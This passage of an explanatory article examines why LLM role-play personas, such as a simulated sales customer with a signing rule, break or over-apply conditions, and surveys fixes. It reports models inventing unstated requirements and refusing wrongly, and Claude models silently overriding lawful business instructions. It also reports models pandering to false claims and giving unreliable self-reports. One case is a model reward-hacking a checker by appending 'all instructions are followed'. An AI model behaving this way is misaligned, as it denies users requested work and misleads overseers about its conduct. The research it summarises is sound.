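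These labels may not describe a fixed trait. In the paired test described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B leaned slightly the other way.

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether the constraint applies. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then replaced internal numbers with those from the version that states the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600, while in scenes without the constraint it changed the odds by a factor of only about 2. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-20B has the information but doesn't use it in the decision.

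That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the title suggests. The probe learned to tell original scenes from edited ones, so it may partly detect traces of the editing. Testing it on unseen scenarios rules out memorised scenes, but not wording habits shared by all the edits. The patch also replaced the numbers at only one layer and one token, and GPT-OSS-20B may represent the constraint elsewhere. And the same model improved by 25 points more with a sentence stating the constraint than with a neutral sentence, so it can clearly use a written condition, and a gate in a persona prompt is one.

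Their account of over-caution has a bigger gap, because they didn't look inside any of the seven models that over-applied constraints. They describe over-caution as a bias towards the cautious answer in models whose routing works, but Qwen3-14B, the model whose routing worked, was one of the balanced models.

Strict errors were common when four models wrote out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 256 to 16,384 tokens. Even at the lowest limit, the accuracy gap between scenes with and without the constraint grew from 28 points to 85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3 to 57 for GPT-5.4. None of the four got more than 22% of the constraint-free scenes right, and raising the limit changed little. Asking ten models to list preconditions or think about the goal had a similar effect.

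The models mentioned the hidden requirement in 82% to 92% of the answers with thinking. So a model that looks for a requirement will usually find one, whether or not the scene contains it, and then act on it. This looks like a trigger error, yet it is the largest effect in a paper that attributes the failures to routing. However, the researchers detected mentions by word overlap, so some of the models may have brought up the requirement only to dismiss it.

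The requirements of a written gate are explicit, so the sales customer may avoid the worst of this. But a model that reasons at length about what a careful buyer would want could add its own conditions. It might also require references before signing, and the customer would then refuse a trainee who had met both real conditions.

### The pull of earlier replies

Models learn by predicting how texts continue, and someone who has said the same thing ten times in a conversation usually says it again. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) puts this tendency in conflict with an instruction.

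Each conversation starts with an instruction from the user, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 scripted replies in which the model appears to have answered "EU". Finally, the user asks a new question and the model writes its own reply. Some instructions, like this one, require a fixed phrase. Others require a whole task, such as translating into Russian when the scripted replies are all in French, or keeping up a casual persona when they are formal and academic.

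This is how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths:

| Model | Fixed phrase | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

A few scripted replies that went against the instruction were often enough to make a model stop following it. With fixed phrases, only six models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three such replies. Generally capable models were affected too, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for why Llama 3.3 70B did so well.

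*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models, using a different kind of test. About a third of the 17 models preferred to copy an answer from a nearby example when it conflicted with the rule in the prompt. Most of the others preferred the answer that fitted the rule.

Camassa and Shiller tested two models both with and without reasoning before answering, and both did better with it. On whole tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 70B from 4% to 60%. But Hermes-4 sometimes made an execution error, reasoning its way to the right answer and then giving the answer that fit the pattern. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

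The results may not all be failures, though. The user in these conversations keeps asking questions and never objects to the wrong answers, so a person in the model's position might conclude that the instruction no longer mattered.

No one has run this experiment with a gate, so this account of the sales customer is an inference. A series of small agreements could lead to a false pass. The trainee asks the customer whether Tuesday suits her, whether the delivery time is acceptable and whether the demonstration was useful, and she says yes each time. None of these answers breaks the signing rule. But when the trainee then asks for a signature without having offered a guarantee, another yes is the obvious continuation.

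The same mechanism could cause false blocks. If she has politely turned the trainee down in every message so far, her rule requires her to break that pattern when the guarantee arrives. Unlike in the experiment, her earlier replies are correct, so the tendency to repeat them could be weaker or harder to notice.

Camassa and Shiller found that models followed instructions better when the replies varied, even if the replies had nothing to do with the questions, and worse when every reply was the same word or phrase. In a role-play test, the customer's speech varies, but each reply may end with the same tag, such as "Not signed", to make scoring easy. After fifteen such replies, a model may copy the tag again even though the customer has just agreed to sign. A tester who sees many false blocks should check whether the customer's words match the tag.

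### The user's wishes

A trainee who wants the customer's signature may say things that aren't true, such as "as I put in writing earlier". *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far models go along with doubtful claims. All 18 models did so more readily when the user gave them a task than when the user just talked about the subject. Their task scores ranged from 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Playing a customer is also a task, so a model might accept a false account of the conversation that it would dispute in an ordinary chat. The customer would then sign because of a trigger error caused by the trainee's confidence.

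A trainee can also contradict the persona prompt openly. Developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user, but models don't always treat it that way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested eight models on direct conflicts between the two. Some models gave an instruction more weight when it was in the system prompt, some gave it less, and for some the placement made little difference.

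*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found signs inside a model that it detects such conflicts early on, but the model resolved them consistently only when the prompt contained a social cue, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. This is consistent with the game masters skipping the dice roll for a self-declared imperial scout, and it is another case of a model detecting something without reliably acting on it.

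### The model's own judgement

A model may also not follow an instruction because it would have written something else. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured this in December with 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had negotiated or writing a staff policy. A model could write what the user asked for or add suggestions labeled as such, but if it weakened or changed the instructions without saying so, AlShikh counted a silent override.

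Each of 15 models received every request once:

| Model | Requests silently overridden |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The Claude rates rise to 46.3% and 35.8% among requests with a complete result. The gap between the Claude models and the others was widest in areas where a document can hurt somebody. In human resources, the two Claude models overrode 66.7% of the more demanding requests, compared with 5.1% for the others. In legal work, the rates were 70.8% and 19.9%.

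AlShikh is chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Writer has its own family of language models, called Palmyra, according to MIT Technology Review's short profile *Waseem AlShikh*. The study therefore comes from a competitor of Anthropic, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat it, although the gap is too large to dismiss on that basis. Repeating it would be especially useful because people can disagree about when an edit weakens an instruction.

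AlShikh also challenged the Claude models over 65 of the overrides, for four turns each. In 75.4% of cases, the model said it had substituted its own judgement. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that tends to go along with a user's claims will often agree with an accusation too. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. Models' reports about themselves are also sometimes unreliable. In Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase conversations, models correctly predicted whether they would follow the instruction 83.5% of the time on average, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of conversations and followed it in 93%.

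None of the business requests involved role-play or a gate. A signing rule is also much less likely to hurt anybody than a staff policy, so we can't use the 42.8% figure to predict how often a customer played by Claude Opus 5.5 will break her rule. The study still shows that recent, very capable models sometimes depart from a clear instruction and write what they are more inclined to produce. If a model treats it as unfair to turn down a nervous trainee over one missing sentence, it might soften the rule in the same way, but nobody has tested that.

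Camassa and Shiller's results give some support to the idea that a model's preferences matter, but a preference that is strong in one format can evidently vanish in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases that were true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", 87% of the time, and to their opposites only 6% of the time. With whole tasks, the gap shrank to one point. Kimi K2 was even 51 points better at keeping up a dislike of being helpful than a liking for it.

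### Is training for helpfulness to blame?

A common explanation for lenient models is that developers train them on people's ratings of their replies. People like agreeable replies, so the models learn to say yes. This would explain why game masters accept bad arguments, why tutors do a student's homework under mild pressure, and why the film narrators broke far fewer commitments when the player stopped pushing.

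But a wish to please the user can't explain the strict errors. A person who asks how to get to a car wash to buy a gift card gains nothing from being told to drive, yet half of the models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested made mistakes of this kind. The silent overrides are an even clearer counterexample, because the model frustrates a user who has said exactly what they want. Helpfulness could still explain these cases if it includes protecting the user or a third party, but then it would explain both giving in and refusing, and couldn't predict which a customer will do.

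Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, can help a model keep following its instructions. Camassa and Shiller compared three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, saved after successive stages of its training, and found that this stage improved resistance to the scripted replies most. People usually suspect preference training of making models too agreeable. The result doesn't rule that out, because the comparison covered only one model and the test had no persuasive user.

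The explanation fits better if it covers the many habits a model learns in training, including agreeing, warning, explaining and being cautious. A model is likely to break a rule that opposes whichever of these habits the scene triggers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse IFEval* that models struggle with instructions that conflict with the standard patterns they learned in alignment training. Huang and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind in their coding agents.

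This version could also explain any result after the fact, since there is always some habit to blame. Rerunning the scenes without the signing rule makes it testable. If the customer then signs for almost everyone, the explanation predicts that most errors will be false passes once the rule is restored, and if she hardly ever signs, it predicts mostly false blocks.

### Finding the cause of a particular mistake

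The studies support all four causes in some setting, but none of them compares the causes on a gate in a role-play. A trainer whose customer keeps making the same mistake can do a small version of that comparison by changing one thing at a time and replaying the scene:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges the condition | Show the transcript to the same model outside the role-play and ask whether the trainee met each condition | It gives the wrong answer |
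| The model judges correctly but doesn't act on it | Ask the same question | It gives the right answer, but the customer still gets it wrong |
| The customer follows the pattern of her earlier replies | Rewrite her earlier replies in a different tone and leave the trainee's messages alone | The mistake becomes rarer |
| The trainee's wishes outweigh the rule | Have the trainee say that they would like to practise being turned down | She stops signing too early |
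| The model's own judgement outweighs the rule | Keep the conditions but make the outcome trivial, such as offering the trainee coffee | She now follows the rule |

Asking the model about the condition directly draws its attention to the guarantee. It may then judge correctly even if it didn't make that judgement while playing the customer, so a wrong answer is more informative than a right one.

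The changes also need repeated runs, because a mistake may disappear by chance and may have more than one cause. Suppose the customer signs without a guarantee in 16 of 20 runs, but in only 6 of 20 after the trainer makes her earlier replies cooler. Her earlier friendliness then probably contributed to many of the false passes, but something else must explain the remaining six.

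## What makes a gate more reliable?

If a simulated customer signs too early or never signs, the trainer can reword the rule, let the model reason before it replies, move the rule from the persona prompt into software, or train the model. Nobody seems to have compared these four remedies on the same role-play gate, so the evidence for each comes from different tasks.

### Wording that decides every case

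The company's one-sentence rule left several cases open. This version decides all four:

> You sign if and only if the trainee has done both of these things in this conversation, in either order: (a) asked how much you can spend, and (b) offered a guarantee and promised to put it in writing.
>
> - Both (a) and (b): agree to sign in your next reply.
> - Only (a): decline and carry on talking.
> - Only (b): decline and carry on talking.
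> - Neither: decline and carry on talking.
>
> A condition that nobody has mentioned is not met. Charm and good arguments don't replace either condition. Never tell the trainee what is missing.

The words "in your next reply" keep the customer from still refusing long after a complete pitch. The sentence about unmentioned conditions comes from a problem in *Think Before You Act* (2026), which describes JevAct, a system that checks AI agents' actions. JevAct was built using yes/no questions that a model wrote from a phone company's policy. One step, turning on roaming, also counted as settled if the user wasn't travelling, so it could look settled when nobody had asked about travel. Adding an instruction that "never discussed" doesn't mean "ruled out" fixed this.

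The four bullet points add nothing logically to "if and only if", but they may still help a model. There seems to be no published experiment that adds or removes only an "otherwise" branch. The rules that Thavarasa and Sukumar listed or tested all state both outcomes, so they can't show whether stating both helps. The best support for the bullet points is indirect. Models rarely guessed conditional requirements that a prompt left out, and some did much better on everyday dilemmas once the prompt included a sentence stating the constraint.

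There is more evidence on making a rule stand out. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule together with other work, such as maths problems. In one version, the rule was part of an ordinary request. In the other, it came first under a heading in capitals, and the prompt ended with a reminder to follow it. The table shows how often the models obeyed:

| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
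|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, no extra work | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary request plus five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Highlighted rule and reminder, five maths problems | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

The reminder probably explains only part of the improvement. In the ordinary version, the model had to complete the original request, such as writing an essay, and then solve the maths problems. The highlighted version kept the rule but dropped the essay, so the model had less to do. This may be why models given a highlighted rule and extra work did better than models given no extra work.

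The kind of rule also mattered. Models almost always obeyed bans on commas or particular words, but adding a single maths problem made DeepSeek-V3.1 omit a required closing phrase 50 percentage points more often. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies at every word, while a closing phrase is needed only at the end. A sales gate contains both kinds of rule, since the customer must refuse at first and sign later. If gates work the same way, a model with an extra task would be more likely to fail to sign than to sign too early. However, there were only six prompts for each kind of rule, and none had a condition.

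A reminder at the start of a long conversation may also lose its effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared short reminders with inserting the whole persona again. On one scale, the persona's score fell by about 5 points between checkpoints without either, and changed by less than 1 point with one. This exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the first stretch of every conversation had no reminder and included an initial decline. Instructions aimed at the specific behaviour that had declined worked better than either method. For the sales customer, this suggests having the software repeat the signing rule, but not her biography, with each trainee message.

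Too much emphasis can make a character talk about her instructions. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) increased small Qwen2.5 models' attention to the system prompt. In the smallest model, which was told to answer only in French, this raised the share of replies fully in French from 31% to 94%. But in a test that forced a slightly larger model to write at length, the share of replies that drifted into discussing the instruction rose from 19% to at least 56%. The paper changed the models' internal processing rather than the prompt's wording, but a customer character whose prompt heavily emphasises a rule about written guarantees might also keep bringing them up, which would give the exercise away.

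### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning helped every model that Xu and colleagues tested with it. The Qwen models described earlier improved, and GPT-OSS 120B passed 12.7% of tasks at low reasoning effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. But the two reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested as game masters had no consistent advantage.

The tasks may explain the difference. Checking a draft helps a model put keywords in exact positions, but a game master has to judge whether wet roof tiles are risky, and longer reasoning can lead to either answer.

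A 2025 test from Meta gives a more direct comparison. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used 1,645 tasks written by people, some with one complicated request and others with rules in a system prompt. The system-prompt tasks are closer to the sales exercise, with an average of 11 turns and about ten requirements. This is how often models met every requirement with minimal and with full thinking:

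| Model | One complex request, minimal → full | System-prompt rules, minimal → full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% → 86.9% | 73.1% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% → 83.4% | 67.0% → 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 78.5% | 54.9% → 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% → 75.9% | 52.9% → 53.8% |

Thinking added 6.8 points on average for the complex requests but only 1.4 for the system-prompt rules. This suggests that more thinking may not fix a persona prompt, though the models are all from 2025 and most of the rules weren't gates.

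The overall pass rate can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models on short prompts with format rules. Thinking lowered the pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. With thinking on, the models got better at rules that need planning, such as overall structure, and worse at rules about exact wording. A trainer who turns on thinking should therefore compare results scene by scene.

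Reasoning can also make a model apply a rule when it shouldn't. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), translation prompts gave a word an unusual meaning and told the model either to use that meaning or to ignore it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the supplied meaning 29% of the time when told to ignore it, and with reasoning it stopped doing so. Qwen3-8B became less selective with reasoning. It used the supplied meaning in 98.6% of all trials, up from 56.7%, so it must have used it in most of the trials that told it not to.

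### Taking the gate away from the character

In the sales exercise, one model reads the conversation, judges two conditions, combines them, remembers the result and plays a grumpy buyer. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) criticises this kind of design in games, where a single prompt narrates, voices every character and rules on what happens. The alternative is to divide the work after each message from the trainee:

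1. One model call, the judge, receives the conversation and answers yes or no to "Has the trainee asked how much the customer can spend?"
2. It answers the same way on whether the trainee has offered a guarantee and promised to put it in writing.
3. Ordinary code stores each "yes", so a condition stays met once the trainee has met it.
4. The code combines the stored answers with "and".
5. A second model call plays the customer. Her persona prompt no longer contains the signing rule, only an instruction for this reply: decline, or agree to sign.
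6. The code records the outcome, whatever the customer says.

A short exercise might go like this:

| What the trainee does | New "yes" | Stored so far | Instruction to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises her firm | None | Nothing | Decline |
| Asks what she has set aside | Budget | Budget | Decline |
| Says the company always stands behind its work | None | Budget | Decline |
| Promises to send a signed two-year guarantee | Guarantee | Both | Agree to sign |

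Applying the rule in code removes some errors completely. Code always applies "and" correctly, and it keeps the record of the budget question after forty messages, whereas a memory system might lose it in a summary. The customer can't reveal the rule if the trainee asks her to step out of the role, because the rule isn't in her prompt. Her temper and earlier replies no longer affect the decision.

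The judge can still mistake a vague assurance for a guarantee. The game masters in the *Call of Cthulhu* test skipped required rolls even though they had almost no character to play. The earlier arithmetic for a two-part gate still applies, because it assumed that the customer combines her two judgements perfectly.

But storing the answers makes a wrong "yes" permanent. Suppose the trainee meets neither condition for 20 messages, and the judge wrongly says "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently. Without storage, the customer signs only if both mistakes happen at the same message, which has a 0.2% chance over the conversation. With storage, the mistakes can happen at different messages. Each has an 18% chance of happening at least once, so the chance of both is 3.3%.

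One safeguard is to make the judge quote the trainee's words with every "yes" and have the code check that the trainee wrote them. This catches invented quotes but not real ones that the judge misread. A second judge call before the code stores a "yes" would help only with mistakes that the judge doesn't make twice.

The customer may also ignore her instruction and say "let's sign" when she should decline. The recorded outcome would still be right, but the trainee would hear the wrong one. The code can check the reply before sending it and ask for another if it doesn't match the recorded outcome.

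### Early systems with functions

Games have used parts of this design for several years. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, from 2024, GPT-4 ran a fantasy game using functions, which are small programs that a model can call. One function rolled dice, and others changed the game's stored state. In one example, a player tries to drink a Super Speed potion but owns only a Super Strength potion, so the function blocks the action. Without the function, the model might have allowed it.

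GPT-4 also played the players' roles, in 24 scenes under six setups. Seven people rated samples of the game master's replies from 1 to 5. The game master scored 4.39 for consistency with both kinds of function, and 3.42 when it could see the game's state but had no functions. Without a dice function, the game often stalled because everyone kept waiting for a roll.

But the functions didn't clearly make the model better at enforcing rules. On reliability, which included rejecting invalid moves, it scored 3.95 with all the functions and 3.86 with neither functions nor stored state, a difference that could be chance. With only the dice function, it often allowed unrealistic moves. The model still decided when to call a function, so a rule in code had no effect unless the model called it. In the sales design, the code sends both questions after every message, which avoids this problem.

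Keeping the state in code didn't guarantee that it was correct either. In 30 short tests, GPT-4 updated the state correctly 46% of the time with the state functions alone, 42% with all functions and 27% when it rewrote the state itself. GPT-4 is long out of date, but letting a model rewrite the whole state is still risky. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a customer-service system, code holds the official state, but a model returns a complete new version each turn, so one bad reply could drop a condition the user had already met. It is safer to let the model answer questions and let only the code change the state.

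*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) compared two versions of its game, ChatRPG. The first put everything into one long prompt. The second used a Narrator that could call functions for battles, injuries and healing, and an Archivist that recorded characters and places. Twelve people played both versions and generally preferred the second. Their average scores rose from 0.68 to 2.33 for a sense of mastery and from 1.00 to 2.25 for a coherent story.

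Many players called the first version overly permissive, and one said that characters in the second wouldn't "just accept anything". This is encouraging, but nobody counted how often either version broke a rule. The second version also had no separate judge for the player's claims, and its designers still planned a tool to stop the model from accepting those claims uncritically.

### Newer tests of the split

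Rules can work better as code than as text. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a model extracted 62 rules from experts' decisions on matters such as appeals over damaged packaging. Five models with these rules in their prompts chose the right action 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% without any rules. A Python version of the same rules scored 76.8% to 79.6% on three sets of real cases. The prompts and the program may have been tested on different cases, so the exact gap is uncertain. The program used no model, so its conditions must have been ones that code could check directly, unlike a promise in a sales talk.

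Two game systems differ in whether code or a model decides if a condition is met. *IF:CARGO* (2026) lets players write if/then rules for robots. A model translates each rule once, and then the game engine checks and runs it. *Elsewise* (2026) lets authors write conditions for a story in ordinary language, and the system checks every condition after each round. This guarantees that no condition is skipped, but a model still has to interpret the story to decide whether each one is met.

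JevAct is the closest recent test of the full design. Before an AI agent books a flight or changes a customer's settings, code checks the facts it can find in the records. A separate model then gives a probability for each yes/no question about the conversation, and a rule in code combines the answers. If the action fails the check, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

All eight agents did better with JevAct on tasks where they helped customers with phone problems. The share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 went from 74.6% to 82.5%.

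The results for airline tasks were weaker, although these tasks are more like the sales gate because they test whether the agent is allowed to book or cancel. Of six agents, four solved more tasks in all three attempts and two solved fewer. The phone tasks had an extra check that stopped agents from giving up too early, which may explain much of their larger gain. The agents also got extra chances to correct themselves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the separate judge.

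JevAct is a lenient gate. An answer counts as "no" only if the judge puts the chance of "yes" at 5% or less, so doubtful cases pass. After two rejected attempts, the next action goes through without a check. This keeps an agent from getting stuck, but in a sales exercise it would let a customer model that kept trying to sign succeed on the third attempt.

### Training on rules

Training can change how a model handles rules in general, though hardly any of it targets role-play gates. *ComplexConstraints*, a 2026 benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, has 75 prompts based on everyday work, with 1,559 requirements in total. One kind of rule is a two-part gate that gives customers an automatic refund if their balance is below a limit, unless their fraud score is too high. According to Surge AI, top models scored under 40%.

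The company also trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 1,000 similar examples. The share of individual requirements it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as for a model roughly 60 times larger. A prompt in the benchmark has about 21 requirements, so this share is a poor guide to how often the model meets all of them.

Meta trained the larger Llama 4 Maverick with a method of its own. One model writes a list of requirements for each prompt, and another checks the replies against it. He and colleagues tested the result on AdvancedIF, and Surge used the same benchmark for its small model. These are the shares of tasks in which the models met every requirement:

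| Model | All tasks, before → after | System-prompt rules, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, trained by Meta | 51.4% → 58.1% | 42.4% → 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by Surge | 28.2% → 36.6% | 22.5% → 34.9% |

Both models improved most on system-prompt rules, which is promising for persona prompts. But they still failed about half or more of those tasks, and the gains may be smaller for stronger models. The test isn't fully independent, because Surge benefits if its kind of data appears to work and it also helped Meta build AdvancedIF. Surge reports no separate score for conditional rules and no comparison with ordinary training data, so the improvement could come from general practice at keeping track of requirements.

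Meta's model averaged 58.1% when it was trained with credit only for meeting every requirement, compared with 53.6% with partial credit. The paper gives 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8%. All-or-nothing credit makes sense for a gate because a customer who stays in character but signs without a guarantee has failed the exercise.

Models can also learn to fool the checker. Early in Meta's training, the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, so the researchers had to add requirements against this. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studied the same problem in training where programs, rather than LLM judges, check the replies. Replies from models trained with a corrected method won 78.1% of comparisons against replies from the usual method, with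 ties counted as half a win.

Training examples for a gate have to include both cases where it opens and cases where it stays closed. The simulated users that learned to withhold secrets had practised with both good and bad chatbots. Training only on refusals could teach a simulated sales customer never to sign.

### Delay, stiffness and false blocks

Every extra step makes the trainee wait longer. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B wrote an average of 4,088 tokens per reply, compared with 767 at low effort. The split design also needs at least two model calls in sequence. ChatRPG became faster when its designers separated the two jobs, because the Archivist could update its records after the player had seen the story. A sales gate can't be delayed in this way, because its decision is needed before the customer speaks. A judge that outputs only probabilities, as in JevAct, saves time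 because it can answer several questions at once without writing any text.

Strict scripts can also make a character dull. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. Its first prompt told it to ask one question at a time and collect at least fifteen responses per session. Participants found it repetitive, so the team wrote a looser prompt. A role-played sales customer told to decline fifteen times could become just as tiresome. To avoid this, the trainer can give her several ordinary objections to raise, as long as none hints at the missing condition.

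The most serious drawback is that a check meant to prevent false passes may cause false blocks. JevAct's developers switched off one check for airline tasks because it flagged 26% of the times an agent ended its work on tasks the agent had otherwise solved. They also removed questions that the judge too often answered with a confident "no". Players may tolerate some strictness, though. Six of the nine players in the study by Berlaimont and colleagues said the checks helped their immersion in the game, while three said they didn't.

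A judge that gives probabilities at least lets the trainer choose which error to risk. If the code stores a "yes" only when the judge is 95% sure, fewer customers will sign too early, but more trainees will have to repeat an offer. A 50% threshold does the opposite. The trainer can try several thresholds on the same paired scenes without running the judge again, because its probabilities stay the same.
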